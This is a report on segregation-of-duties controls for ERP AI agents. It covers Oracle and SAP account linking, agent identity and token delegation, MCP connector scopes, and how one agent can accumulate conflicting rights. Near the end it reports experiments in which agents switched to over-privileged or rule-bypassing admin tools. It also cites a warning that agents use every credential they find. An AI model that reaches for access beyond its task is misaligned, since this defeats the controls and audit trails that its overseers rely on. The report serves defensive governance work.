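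Oracle added the ability to import role data from other applications in release 25A, the first of 2025. An administrator exports an Excel template, enters one row for each role that a user holds in an application such as Workday, and imports the file. An application can also send the data through an API. Oracle's *Import Role-Assignment Data* lists user name, first name, last name and email address as required in every row. Each import replaces all the data from the previous one, so if someone uploads Salesforce rows without the Workday rows, the Workday roles disappear from the analysis.

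Imported data names only roles, but release 26A added user-defined feeds that also list the permissions inside them, as Oracle's *Create Application Connectors for Deep SOD Analysis* explains. A company builds two text files for each application. The first file assigns users to security groups and has columns for the user's ID, names and email address. The second shows which permissions each group contains. The group's name appears in both files and joins them:

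svc-buyer → Supplier Admin → Edit Bank Details

The tool can then test for the permission to edit bank details, whatever the company has called the group. But the join works only if the names match exactly. If one file has "Supplier Admin" and the other "Supplier_Admin", the tool cannot link the account to the permission. After loading the files, the company has to synchronise the access data and the users before the tool can analyse them.

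According to Oracle's *Access Controls Supports Imported Data Sources*, an Oracle entitlement can draw on only one data source. Suppose that staff can maintain suppliers in Fusion or in a procurement application with its own feed, and can make payments in Fusion or in a treasury application with its own feed. The company needs four entitlements to describe these two duties, but a model can hold only three, so it has to split the test into several models or use filters for single access points. If it splits the test, it should check that the models together cover all four combinations of supplier system and payment system.

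Oracle supplies some ready-made models that join data sources. *Access Controls Supports EPM-FCCS and OCI Data Sources* lists one for people who are both service administrators in OCI and security administrators in Fusion. The others it names also pair Fusion with another Oracle product, so they are of little help to a company that keeps its supplier records in non-Oracle software.

Oracle's *Feature Summary* documents for the next two releases, 26B and 26C, list no new access-data feed and no change to account linking, though 26C added a dashboard for conflicts within a single role. In April 2026, Oracle announced new settings for matching identities and accounts in Access Governance, a separate product.

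### Matching by email address

Oracle's tool links accounts by creating "global users". A synchronisation job compares records from all sources and gives matching records the same global user name. According to Oracle's *Global Users*, the last matching record supplies that name, and the other records become "related users". The tool then treats all the matching records as one party.

Email is the default basis for a match. An administrator can replace it or add first name, last name and user name. Oracle's *Configure Global Users* explains that records must then agree on every chosen attribute, or they produce separate global users.

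Requiring more attributes to match reduces wrong links between accounts but increases missing ones. If, for illustration, each of three attributes matches for 95% of people with two accounts, and mismatches are independent, all three match for about 86% of them (0.95³). The tool would then treat roughly one person in seven as two parties. User name is a poor choice of attribute when each system has its own naming convention. Oracle says global users can handle a change such as a new surname after marriage, but that works only if last name is not one of the chosen attributes or if every system records the change.

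Matching accounts on too few attributes can merge different people into one. Oracle's implementation guide mentions set-ups in which one global user ID covers more than one person. If one clerk maintains suppliers and another pays them, but both use the address accounts@company.example, they could appear as a single person who does both.

Oracle recommends reviewing the global users after each change, and gives the example of an employee who has set up a second, "ghost" account with the same email address. The example assumes that email is the only attribute and that the two accounts appear as two global users, which is a little puzzling because by Oracle's own rule they should appear as one global user with a related user. The review is still useful, since the page shows how many data sources each global user has accounts in. If the company knows that an agent works in four applications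 and the page shows one, three links are missing.

When an administrator saves a new selection of attributes, the tool deletes all existing global users, the results of access models and the incidents that controls have recorded. The company then has to run everything again. It can export the old results to a spreadsheet first, and probably should if auditors rely on them. The best time to choose the attributes is before the first controls go live, but many companies already had controls running before they had any agents.

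### Service accounts with no personal email

Email works as a key for employees because they usually have one address each, but a service account may have none. Oracle's tool typically takes names and email addresses from the user's person record in Fusion. Software often has no such record, in which case the tool fills the name and email fields with "unknown" followed by the user name.

An agent's Fusion account might therefore have the email value "unknown AP_AGENT", while its procurement account, imported through a feed with an email column, might have procurement-bot@company.example. Email matching would leave these accounts separate because the values differ. Two accounts with the same user name and no address might match by accident if the tool compares the substitute values and fills them in the same way for both sources. A company would need to test this before relying on it.

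Whoever prepares a file of role data for import must enter something in the email column, and that entry determines which party the account belongs to. The table shows how Oracle's default rule applies to an agent with two accounts.

| Email value on the agent's accounts | Result |
|---|---|
| The same address, which no other account uses | The tool links the accounts correctly |
| A different address on each | The tool tests two parties and misses any conflict between them |
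| The address of a team that runs many integrations | The tool merges the agent with the team's other accounts and may report false conflicts |
| The address of the employee responsible for the agent | The tool merges the agent with that employee |
| An "unknown" value in Fusion and a real address elsewhere | The tool tests two parties and misses any conflict between them |

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own address and record it in every system. This requires a person record, or some other reliable way to put the address into Fusion. Using the address of the employee responsible for the agent confuses whose accounts these are with who is responsible for them, and it merges the employee and the agent into one party. If the employee approves invoices and the agent enters them, the merged party appears to have a conflict, even though the company may have intended that division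 of work.

SAP's master IDs avoid the problem with email because an administrator can map any account to any master. But the administrator has to know which accounts belong together, and neither product can infer this from a list of accounts alone. The developer who set up the agent's connectors may be the only person who knows.

### A development bank that joined SAP to other systems

*Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Cross-System SoD Monitoring Using SAP GRC* (Pandya, 2022), published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, describes how much work a cross-system check can take. A development bank with operations in several countries wanted to find users with conflicting rights in different applications. It had SAP systems for finance and purchasing, non-SAP applications for treasury, loan funds and cash holdings, and access to SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other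 payment instructions. A conflict across such systems could let one person misstate a loan or make a fraudulent transfer.

The bank had been comparing reports of user access by hand. It rejected third-party software because of the cost and extended SAP's tool to the other systems instead. The work took about ten months and involved a risk manager, an analyst, an SAP specialist and the people who administered access to the financial applications.

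No ready-made rules covered all these systems. SAP supplies rulesets for some non-SAP products, including Oracle, JD Edwards and PeopleSoft, but does not list the bank's treasury and loan applications among them. The team listed every permission in each application, grouped the permissions into functions such as creating a supplier or processing a payment, and identified which combinations of functions were dangerous. It wrote the rules using only permissions and put a placeholder where SAP's format requires an action, which is neater than the dummy transaction in the BPC example.

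The team also had to prepare the data by hand. They converted user and permission records into 11 text files in SAP's format and wrote a program to load them. Some entries were wrong, and the team corrected them as problems appeared. One configuration field had to be left blank for systems outside SAP, which the team learned only by asking SAP's support staff.

Some user IDs in the other applications also did not follow the bank's standard or match its central user directory. The tool failed to recognise them during loading, and the team corrected the files manually. These errors were fairly easy to find because the load failed. If a file had contained another employee's valid ID by mistake, the load would presumably have succeeded and attributed one employee's rights to another.

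Pandya reports that the project replaced a slow manual comparison and led managers to define mitigating controls for the conflicts it found. The article does not give the number of conflicts or the losses before and after the project, so it is better evidence of the effort than of the benefit. Pandya also treats building the ruleset as a one-time task, with later changes going through the bank's normal change process. That may suit a stable treasury application, but it would work less well for an agent, because developers can add a tool in an afternoon that gives the agent a permission missing from the original inventory.

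The files also have to stay current. According to ERP Today, SAP's newer GRC product analyses current system data instead of relying on batch reports. But if some of a user's rights come from a text file, the combined result cannot be more current than that file.

### How the number of pairs grows

The bank's team had to consider which functions in six systems might be dangerous together. A smaller example shows how quickly that task grows. Suppose that a company has n systems with k functions each. The number of pairs of functions is:

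- pairs within one system = n × k(k − 1)/2
- pairs across two systems = k² × n(n − 1)/2

The company has four systems with five functions in each, so its 20 functions form 190 possible pairs. Of these, 40 lie within a single system. The other 150, or 79%, span two systems, and a ruleset that tests one system at a time covers none of them.

| Systems, with five functions each | Pairs within one system | Pairs across two systems |
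|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 |
| 4 | 40 | 150 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 |

A fifth system adds 10 pairs of functions within itself and 100 pairs with functions in the existing systems. This count includes every possible pair, and most are probably harmless, such as approving holiday requests in the personnel system and confirming deliveries in the warehouse system. The count also doesn't show how many parties hold both functions in a pair.

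At ten minutes each, someone who knows the business could judge all 150 pairs in 25 hours. Translating the dangerous pairs into permissions takes longer, as the bank's ten months suggest. The tool can then apply the finished rules to an agent only across the accounts it has linked. If an agent has an account in each of the four systems and the tool has linked only three, it still tests the ten pairs within the fourth account but misses the 75 pairs between that account and the other three, which are half of the agent's cross-system pairs.

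## Whose rights an ERP agent uses

A ruleset tests accounts, so its results apply to an agent only if the agent works through a tested account. When a clerk asks an agent to change a supplier's address, the ERP system may receive the change from the clerk's account, the agent's own account, or an account shared with other programs. One agent can use all three in a single task, because each of its tools may sign in with a different account.

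### Four identity arrangements

Programs usually identify themselves to each other with tokens. An identity service issues each token, a short-lived digital pass that names the person or program behind a request. The ERP system reads the token, finds the matching account and checks that account's rights.

With delegated access, the token identifies the user who called the agent. If a clerk cannot release payments, an agent working for that clerk cannot either. An agent with its own identity has its own account and roles, much as a new employee would. A service account also belongs to software, but several programs may share it, and it may have existed before the agent.

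A stored credential is a key or password that an administrator saves in one of the agent's tools. The tool sends it with every call, no matter who made the request. The credential may open a service account, so the two arrangements can overlap. Stored credentials are worth separating because they let everyone who can use the agent also use the rights behind the credential, including people who hold none of those rights themselves.

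| Arrangement | Account that the system checks | Name in its log | What the ruleset tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | The user's | The user's, in some designs with the agent's | The user, as before |
| Agent's own identity | The agent's | The agent's | The agent, if the access data includes its account |
| Service account | The service account | The service account's | The service account, but not which programs use it |
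| Stored credential | The account or application that owns the credential | That account's or application's | That account, if the access data includes it, but not the staff who can use it through the agent |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the problem with shared accounts in a post about connecting agents to SAP. Many early integrations sent every request through one SAP service user, so SAP could not check the rights of the person who asked, and its log showed the same name for everyone. Shared accounts also tend to accumulate rights. If an analyst and a payments clerk both use the agent, the shared user needs enough rights for both jobs, and the analyst can then access payments through the agent.

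### A request through SAP's Joule

SAP's *Agent Identity*, a page on how SAP identifies and checks agents, gives the example of a user who asks Joule to reconcile last month's invoices. The work needs one agent in S/4HANA, for finance, and another in Ariba, SAP's procurement product. If a clerk in accounts payable makes the request, it passes through four stages:

1. The clerk signs in. Joule hands the sign-in to SAP Cloud Identity Services, which commonly passes it on to the company's own identity provider. SAP's service then issues a token for Joule.
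2. Joule compares the clerk's role assignments with a list that maps each function to a role. This determines what the clerk can ask for.
3. Joule sends the work to the two agents through the Agent Gateway, which checks whether the clerk may use each of them.
4. Each application checks the request against its own authorisations, including limits on particular data.

According to SAP, when Joule calls one of its functions in the application, the identity service exchanges the clerk's Joule token for one that the application accepts, so the call arrives in the clerk's name. The role assignments in the second stage are a synchronised copy that can be out of date, so Joule might still offer a function that the clerk is no longer allowed to use. The application should refuse the call, because it checks the clerk's current rights.

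In a compliance brief for Joule agents dated June 17, SAP (2026) states that an agent acting for a person holds a subset of that person's permissions. Written out, the agent's effective rights are

E = R(u) ∩ S(g)

where R(u) is the set of rights that user u holds, S(g) is the scope of agent g, and the intersection contains only the rights that appear in both. Take a branch accountant who can maintain suppliers and release payments, a toxic combination that the company has accepted with a monthly review. If the scope of an invoice-matching agent leaves out payments, the agent cannot combine the two rights, even though the accountant can. Without a separate scope, the agent gets everything in R(u), including the conflict. It could then create and pay twenty suppliers in an afternoon, and the monthly review would come too late for most of them.

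The brief describes this limit as already in force, but in slides from July, SAP (2026) marks the check that intersects the two sets of rights as including roadmap items. *Agent Identity* lists the check between an agent and its tools for release in the second half of 2026. The two accounts are compatible only in a narrow sense: a call in the clerk's name cannot exceed the clerk's rights in the application, and the full set of those rights is technically a subset of itself. A company that relies on a narrower scope, as the branch in the example would, needs to confirm that its own systems have the newer check.

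The brief describes more detailed logging for agents than many ERP systems keep for people. For each action, SAP records the agent's identity, the permissions in effect, and what the agent did, including attempts that the system blocked. When the agent acts for a user, the record also names that user and the scope of the delegation. An auditor could use this to separate the supplier changes that a clerk typed from those that an agent made for the clerk. It is less clear which name appears on the business document itself, such as in an invoice's "created by" field, but creating one test invoice would show this.

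Agents from other suppliers connect slightly differently. In SAP's example, an outside procurement agent checks the status of a purchase order by signing in to SAP's identity service and sending a query through the gateway to an SAP procurement agent. The outside agent never receives credentials for S/4HANA. ASUG, a user group for SAP customers, lists this agent-to-agent route among those that SAP recommends, along with an MCP gateway in SAP's integration software.

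### SAP agents that act for no user

The subset rule in SAP's brief applies to agents that act on behalf of a person, but not all agents act for someone. SAP's *Getting to Know Joule Agents* describes agents that start when a business event occurs, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that some would run in the background on a schedule. Customers can also build unattended processes. SAP's *Joule Studio* describes a workflow that queries S/4HANA every week for unmatched invoices and emails a summary. That workflow only reads data, but one that also corrected the invoices would need rights to change them, and nobody would be signed in to supply those rights.

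SAP's July slides list two main scenarios, an agent that acts in a person's name and an agent that acts on its own. The identity service holds an agent user with its own ID, roles and policies. When the agent acts alone, R(u) drops out of the formula, and the agent user's roles and policies become the limit. An administrator could give the agent user rights to both maintain suppliers and run payments without breaking the subset rule, because there is no person whose rights the agent could exceed.

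According to the brief, SAP also subjects Joule agents to the same role-based authorisations and approval workflows as staff. A company can therefore test an agent user with its existing ruleset, provided that the access-data feed includes the account. The company could also use the agent user's Global User ID to link accounts, with the same limits as for staff.

SAP's *Integration, Security, Ethics & Governance*, which sets out the architecture SAP is building towards, describes another option, in which users grant an agent a bounded subset of their own permissions for unattended work. Each of the agent's rights then comes from a person, which seems better than giving the agent a broad role. But this raises a problem for segregation of duties if an agent can use grants from several people in one run. Suppose one employee grants the right to maintain suppliers and another grants the right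 to release payments. Each grant covers only part of its owner's permissions, but together they give the agent the same rights as the clerk with the invented cleaning company. A ruleset that tests the two employees finds no conflict, because neither has one. The company would have to test the grants together, as the agent's rights, and withdraw a grant when its owner changes jobs.

Friedrich and Sommer of SAP warn in *SAP Cloud Identity Services Overview, Strategy & Roadmap* that agents use every credential and authorisation they find to perform a task, which is a good reason to keep their rights narrow. An employee may never open the screens that a forgotten role unlocks, but an agent may use that role if another route fails.

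### A request through Oracle AI Agent Studio

Oracle customers build agents for the Fusion applications in AI Agent Studio, where an agent or group of agents is called an "agent team". In Oracle's example, a line manager who has signed in to Fusion asks the Team Management Agent for details of an employee who reports to him. Fusion has a record of his roles and the employees he manages. It first checks whether he may run this agent team. The agent then calls the interface for employee records using the manager's session, and Fusion applies his roles and data restrictions before it returns anything. If he asked about an employee he doesn't manage, the agent could retrieve only what he could see on the ordinary screen.

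The agent team's security settings determine who can start the agent, and Fusion's ordinary security determines what the agent can then do. Only the ordinary security matters much for an SoD ruleset, because it uses the rights that the ruleset already tests. Letting more employees start the agent gives them no new rights over Fusion data.

Oracle can also carry the user's identity through a second product and back. In a test by Oracle, an agent sent a request to Oracle Integration Cloud, a service that links applications, and that service then called Fusion. The agent produced a signed token that named the user, and Oracle Integration read the name and requested a Fusion token for the same user. Two users asked for the same worker's email address. The first, who worked in human resources, received it. The second worked in supply chain management and had permission to run the integration but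 not to read worker records, so Fusion refused the request with a "403 Forbidden" error. The test covered only two users and one read operation, but it shows that the refusal came from Fusion and not from the agent's judgement.

If the two products use separate identity domains, which are separate directories of users, the set-up requires the same username in both. As in account linking, the same username can belong to different people. If "jlee" were Jessica Lee in one directory and James Lee in the other, the agent would act with the wrong person's rights.

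Oracle's *API Authentication in Fusion AI Agent Studio with OCI Identity* warns that companies must treat a program that can request tokens "as a user" as highly privileged. Such a program uses a private key to sign statements about which user it represents, normally the one who is signed in. Someone who stole the key or controlled the program could name the supplier clerk in one request and the payments clerk in the next, and so use both clerks' rights. No single user account would show a conflict, and there is no reason for a ruleset to test the key.

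### Runs that start from a schedule, an email or another program

Oracle states that every action carries the running user's Fusion token. In a chat, the running user is the person typing. A workflow can also start at a scheduled time, when an email arrives, or when another program calls its webhook, a web address that triggers the workflow. These three triggers don't all use the same identity. Oracle's *Triggers* explains how to set them up but not whose identity each one uses.

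The rule is clearest for workflows triggered by email. Oracle's *Email Trigger in Workflow Agents* describes a workflow that creates suppliers and runs with the role security of whoever created the email account in AI Agent Studio. The workflow checks a mailbox folder every few minutes, reads the spreadsheet attached to each new message, creates a supplier in Fusion with the name and tax details it finds, and replies to the sender.

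The sender may have no Fusion account. A mailbox rule filters which messages reach the folder, by sender or subject line for example, and if a company filters loosely, strangers can start the creation of a supplier. Fusion receives the request as coming from an administrator who is authorized to make it. That administrator needs the right to create suppliers to get the workflow running, so an IT account acquires a business duty. The ruleset will test the account and may find a conflict, perhaps with a payments right that the administrator needed for another workflow, but it will attribute the conflict to a person who never handles suppliers.

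In Oracle's example, the workflow does not fill in a bank account, so it performs only some of the steps in the fraud described at the start of this report. Adding that field to the spreadsheet would be easy, but a company should treat it as a major change.

For scheduled runs, a builder can choose a service account, but this requires an extra privilege, which Oracle identifies as the Fai Batch Job Manager duty role. An Oracle customer described a case without a service account in a question posted in April, *AI Agent Security and Access* (2026). The customer's agent created and updated transactions on a schedule, and the "created by" field showed the name of the employee who had built the agent. An auditor reading those records would have concluded that a developer was entering transactions.

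The customer tried to fix this by creating a user called AI_AGENT and building the agent under that name. But the new user then needed access both to set up agents and to enter transactions. That account could therefore rewrite an agent's instructions and post whatever the agent produced, which is arguably itself a toxic combination. It also goes against Oracle's advice to separate the rights to build agents, run them and use service accounts. This is one customer's report about one configuration, and Oracle's service-account option may be a cleaner solution. Even so, the "created by" field is worth checking on the first transactions that any scheduled agent enters.

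When another program starts the agent, the type of token determines whose rights the agent uses. Oracle's *Invoking Fusion AI Agents from External Apps* lists several ways for the program to obtain a token, including client credentials and user assertions. With client credentials, the program signs in as itself, using its own ID and secret. Oracle recommends this for access without a user. With a user assertion, the program names a user and the agent runs on that user's behalf.

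Delegated access can be hard to distinguish from access under an application's own identity. Oracle's *Enable Applications to Access Fusion Applications Agents* describes a worker who types a message in Oracle's warehouse software. The software requests a token with its own configured credentials and passes the message and the token to the agent. If the software obtained the token with client credentials, the token would represent the software, and every worker using it would have the same rights in Fusion, even though the exchange looks like delegated access because a worker started it. Oracle's *Expand agent team access beyond Fusion Applications* requires the same user identity to exist in both applications, which is necessary for delegation but does not guarantee it. The administrator who sets up the connection has to check which kind of token it uses.

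### Tools that call services outside Fusion

Oracle says the agent, its tools and its runs all operate "inside the Fusion Applications security boundary". That fits John Smith's request, which never left Fusion. AI Agent Studio also has tools for calling other services. An External REST tool calls a web interface that the builder specifies, and an MCP tool connects to a server that offers agents a set of tools.

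External REST tools use a stored credential. The builder configures the sign-in once and the tool applies it to every call, which Oracle's *Connect Your AI Agent to the Real World* presents as a convenience. According to Oracle's *Unlocking External Intelligence for AI Agents*, an MCP tool can use an API key, a signed token or client credentials, or no credential if the server is public. Several agents can share one MCP server.

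The most detailed evidence is about calls to Oracle's own integration service. Oracle's *Integrating Fusion Application AI Agent Studio with OIC as an External System* compares the available methods for making these calls, and only one passes on the signed-in user's identity.

| Tool and sign-in method | Identity that Oracle Integration receives |
|---|---|
| Business object with a user assertion | The signed-in user |
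| External REST with client credentials | The calling application |
| External REST with a stored username and password | A shared integration user |
| MCP with client credentials | The calling application |
| MCP with a signed token | One fixed user, whoever is asking |

Oracle generally prefers client credentials for both External REST and MCP. This is sensible advice about passwords, but it means that the recommended set-up does not carry the user's identity. The method that does, the business object, requires the company to configure each integration as a tool by hand. MCP lets the agent discover and choose tools at run time, but a company that wants this with Oracle Integration has to give up the user's identity on those calls.

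Losing the user's identity can also affect data inside Fusion, because many integrations read and write Fusion records. If an agent calls one of them with client credentials, the integration receives no username, so it has to call Fusion with its own account. A clerk's request would then return to Fusion under the integration's name instead of the clerk's. If the integration's account can change supplier bank details, the clerk can change them through the agent, even though Fusion would have blocked the agent from making the same change directly.

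So the boundary holds only for tools that call Fusion with the user's token. Oracle is more careful in a post on security design, where it tells customers that custom tools may need explicit design to preserve identity and calls this "not an assumed platform guarantee". It also notes that an over-privileged technical account can leave an audit trail that shows what happened but not whether the action was appropriate for the user's authority.

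The people who add these tools therefore make access decisions for everyone who uses the agent. They need the privilege "Create and Edit Backends for Visual Builder Studio", according to *How do I use AI Agent Studio?* (Mathew, 2025). The name does not mention agents, credentials or access, so a reviewer who searches the list of privileges for "agent" will not find it. A builder with this privilege could connect an agent to a payment service, and every user of the agent could then reach that service with no change to anyone's roles.

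### Other ways to carry the user's identity

AWS offers an alternative to the shared SAP user that differs usefully from Oracle's design. An analyst signs in to Amazon Quick, an AI assistant, through the company's identity provider and asks about overdue invoices. A server that links agents to SAP exchanges the analyst's existing token for one that SAP accepts. Because the exchange requires a token from a real sign-in, the server, unlike the holder of a signing key, cannot name a user of its choice.

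SAP finds the analyst's account by email address, then applies the analyst's own authorisations. AWS's final test is to check that SAP's security audit log names the analyst and not a service account. This is a good test for any agent and takes a few minutes. However, if the log names only the analyst, a reader cannot tell which actions were the analyst's and which were the agent's.

An agent's delegated rights can still be broad. AWS's sample configuration enables reading, writing, creating, updating and deleting. An agent with these settings can do whatever the user can do through the SAP interfaces it reaches, even though the analyst in the example only wanted to read invoices. An administrator can disable every operation except reading, which would give the agent only some of the user's rights.

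*Token Exchange for AI Agents*, published by WSO2, which sells identity software, describes a token with one field for the user and another for the acting agent. With both fields, the receiving system can check the user's rights and still record that an agent made the change. But an ERP system that reads only the user field will produce the same log as it would without the agent field.

Microsoft gives agents their own identities in Entra, its identity service. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth protocols* covers agents that act for a user and agents that act autonomously, and rules out interactive sign-in for both, so neither an agent nor an employee can log in at a screen with an agent's identity. Dynamics 365, Microsoft's ERP product, relies on Entra for sign-in, but an agent's roles in Dynamics are decided separately, and a ruleset has to test those roles. NetSuite's AI connector relies on existing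 NetSuite permissions. A company can set up a NetSuite user for the agent alone, which gives the agent its own identity, or have employees connect as themselves, which is delegated access.

### Delegated access in one system and in several

If every call within one ERP system carries the user's identity, the agent's effective rights stay within R(u). So if a ruleset correctly finds no toxic combination for the user, the agent has none either while it works for that user. The company needs no new rules for this case, but it may need to revisit old exceptions, such as conflicts it accepted because a person could do only limited damage before the next review.

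Under delegation, the users' accounts stay separate, but the same agent may do the work for both users. A clerk can ask an agent to enter an invoice, and a manager can ask the same agent to check it and record the approval. The log shows two names, each with the proper rights, which satisfies a two-person rule. If the agent misread the bank account number the first time, it may well misread it again, and a manager who relies on its summary will approve the error. The manager adds protection only by checking something other than that summary.

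Across several systems, delegation limits the agent to the user's combined rights. With two systems,

E ⊆ R₁(u) ∪ R₂(u)

where R₁(u) and R₂(u) are the user's rights in each. The agent can still exercise a conflict that spans the two, but only one that the user already had. Finding it is the familiar problem of linking the user's accounts. Here delegated access may even help, because it cannot work until something connects those accounts: a Global User ID at SAP, a username at Oracle, an email address in AWS's design. A company could give its access-risk tool the same key.

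A stored credential in the second system removes the user from half of the formula:

E ⊆ R₁(u) ∪ R₂(c)

Now R₂(c) is whatever the credential c allows, and it is the same for every user. Suppose a clerk maintains suppliers in Fusion and has no account in the company's treasury application, but the agent's tool holds a credential there that can release payments. The clerk can ask the agent both to maintain suppliers and to release payments. A perfect check of the clerk's accounts would find the first right and a check of the credential's account would find the second, but each right is acceptable on its own. The conflict exists only in the agent's configuration, which neither check covers.

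## How one agent collects conflicting rights through connectors

To find a conflict that exists only in an agent's configuration, a company has to work out what the agent can do through each connector and combine the results into the agent's effective rights. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a close equivalent, effective authority, as every operation that an agent can cause at a given moment, including those it reaches through a credential or a tool server.

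### Tools, tokens and accounts

Three things limit an agent's actions through a connector. The connector offers certain tools, the token carries scopes (named permissions such as "read files"), and the account behind the token has its own entitlements. An action succeeds only if all three allow it, so for connector i

Eᵢ = Tᵢ ∩ Kᵢ ∩ Aᵢ

where Tᵢ is the set of actions that the tools can perform, Kᵢ the set that the token permits and Aᵢ the set that the account allows. For n connectors, the agent's effective rights are

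E = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

The order of these steps matters when an agent has two connectors to the same system. Suppose one connector offers a payment tool but signs in with an account that can only enter invoices, while the other signs in with an account that can pay but offers only reading tools. The agent cannot make a payment through either. Someone who pooled the tools, tokens and accounts first would find both a payment tool and a payment account, and would wrongly report that the agent can make payments.

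Some MCP servers require no token, so K drops out of the formula and a caller can do whatever the tools and the server's own account allow. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live MCP servers and found that 40.55% of them exposed their tools without authentication.

Tools may not really limit what an agent can do either. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a plug-in for publishing blog posts that can also start other programs on the computer and copy files without restriction. Its name gives no hint of this, so whoever fills in T has to read the code. MCP servers often run on a user's own machine with little isolation, and a tool that can read any file there may find the passwords for other connectors. Even the union then understates the agent's access, because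 the formula assumes that the connectors are separate.

Collecting the three sets of permissions takes work because each system describes them differently. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that permission models remain inconsistent even among tools that use MCP. Someone has to map "write access to vendor objects" in one system and "supplier admin" in another to the same duty.

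An agent can also hold conflicting rights at different times. If it can create suppliers in March, loses that access in April and gains access to payments in May, a calculation for any single day shows no conflict, even though in May it can pay a supplier it created in March. Parkinson and colleagues address a similar problem within one session. Their proposed design still counts sensitive access after the agent gives it up, because the agent may still have the information it read. A session is too short for purchasing, since weeks can pass between creating a supplier and first paying it. A company would have to combine the rights the agent held over at least that long.

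### An invoice agent with four connectors

Suppose a company uses one agent to process invoices and gives it four connectors. The table leaves out read-only rights.

| Connector | Tools offer | Token permits | Account allows | Effective right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier portal | Create suppliers | Any change in the portal | Create suppliers, answer suppliers' questions | Create suppliers |
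| ERP system | Enter invoices, change suppliers | Any change in finance | Enter invoices | Enter invoices |
| Workflow tool | Approve invoices | Any approval | Approve invoices, approve holiday requests | Approve invoices |
| Bank platform | Release payments | Release payments | Release payments | Release payments |

The agent can now perform every step from adding a supplier to making a payment, except placing the order and confirming the delivery. Its four rights form six pairs, all of which this example treats as conflicts.

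| Pair of rights | What could go wrong | Smallest joint check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices and release payments | The agent misreads an amount and pays it | ERP system and bank |
| Create suppliers and enter invoices | It enters a false invoice from a supplier that it created | Portal and ERP system |
| Create suppliers and release payments | It pays a wrong account number that it put in the supplier's record | Portal and bank |
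| Enter invoices and approve them | It approves its own mistake | ERP system and workflow tool |
| Create suppliers and approve invoices | It approves an invoice from a supplier that nobody else has checked | Portal and workflow tool |
| Approve invoices and release payments | It approves and pays an invoice that should have been rejected | Workflow tool and bank |

The agent's account in each system has only one of the four rights, so running each system's own ruleset separately finds no conflicts. Checking the ERP system and the bank together finds one conflict. Adding the portal brings the total to three, and adding the workflow tool brings it to six. If the checking tool loads the access data from all four systems but doesn't link the accounts to the same agent, it finds no conflicts.

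Partial linking produces results that are easier to mistake for complete ones. If the tool links the portal account to the ERP account, and the workflow account to the bank account, but does not link these two groups to each other, it reports two conflicts. A reviewer might fix those two and consider the agent safe, although the tool never tested the other four pairs as rights held by one party.

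The number of conflicts is a poor measure of the danger. Removing either the bank connector or the portal connector leaves three conflicts, but removing the bank connector is safer because a person then has to release every payment and has a chance to stop a bad one. With only the portal connector removed, the agent can still enter, approve and pay an invoice from an existing supplier with nobody else involved.

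### Broad token scopes

The accounts in the example have narrow roles, which limits the damage from the broad tokens for the portal and the ERP system. Real accounts often have broader roles. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a service for storing software code, with an older type of token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, in every repository the user can access. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. People choose broad tokens largely to avoid changing them for every task.

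Administrators can also find it hard to tell which scope is narrower. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. An app that needs to list and create permission grants in Microsoft's system can use either of two permissions. One reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation), and the other reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4 on its four-level privilege scale, so an administrator can't use the scale to tell which is narrower.

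For about 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks that Xu tested, there was no single smallest grant, because each competing grant allowed something that another did not. The figure for Google was 3.2%. An agent can read project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either a scope that covers 286 methods, including some that make changes, or a read-only scope that covers 565. A company worried about leaks may prefer the first. The second is usually better for segregation of duties, because an agent that can only read cannot create a supplier or release a payment. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages do not measure how often working agents face this choice.

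The default in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can also produce a broad token. Under the MCP specification, a client should request every scope on the server's list if the server does not name the scope that a request needs. The list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic functions require, but if a developer lists every scope, every new client will get a token for all of them.

Experiments give some support to Friedrich and Sommer's warning that agents use whatever rights they find. In a test from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student. When an ordinary enrolment tool returned a temporary service error, the model switched to an administrative interface that bypassed all the business rules, although two other ordinary tools were available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool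 with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. An invoice agent that also has the right to approve could take a similar shortcut when an approver doesn't answer.

### Connectors added one request at a time

A company would probably add the four connectors in the example one at a time. The accounts-payable team might request the ERP connector in January so that the agent can enter invoices. If the agent is stopping at every unknown supplier by March, an administrator might then add the portal. The workflow tool might follow in May to clear overdue approvals, and the bank platform in July. These additions would create zero, one, two and three new conflicts respectively. If every pair of rights conflicts and each connector brings one right, the kth connector adds k − 1 conflicts.

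Each request has a sensible reason, and a reviewer who considers only the new right will find nothing wrong with it. SafePaaS's *Why Your AI Strategy Is Only as Strong as Your AI Governance* therefore recommends testing all of an agent's rights together whenever its scope changes. SafePaaS sells software for this purpose and gives no data for its claim that agents gather privileges within minutes during testing. The recommendation is still sound, because testing the July request alone would miss all three conflicts it creates.

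Asking a person to approve each extension may not help much. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably harmless. But the prompts rarely reflect the access the agent already has, so even a careful user may lack the information to know when to refuse.

Tokens can accumulate scopes in the same way. When an agent needs an additional scope, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the client request it together with the scopes it already has, so that other tasks keep working. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how scopes build up over time because developers request more for new features but do not give up those used by retired features.

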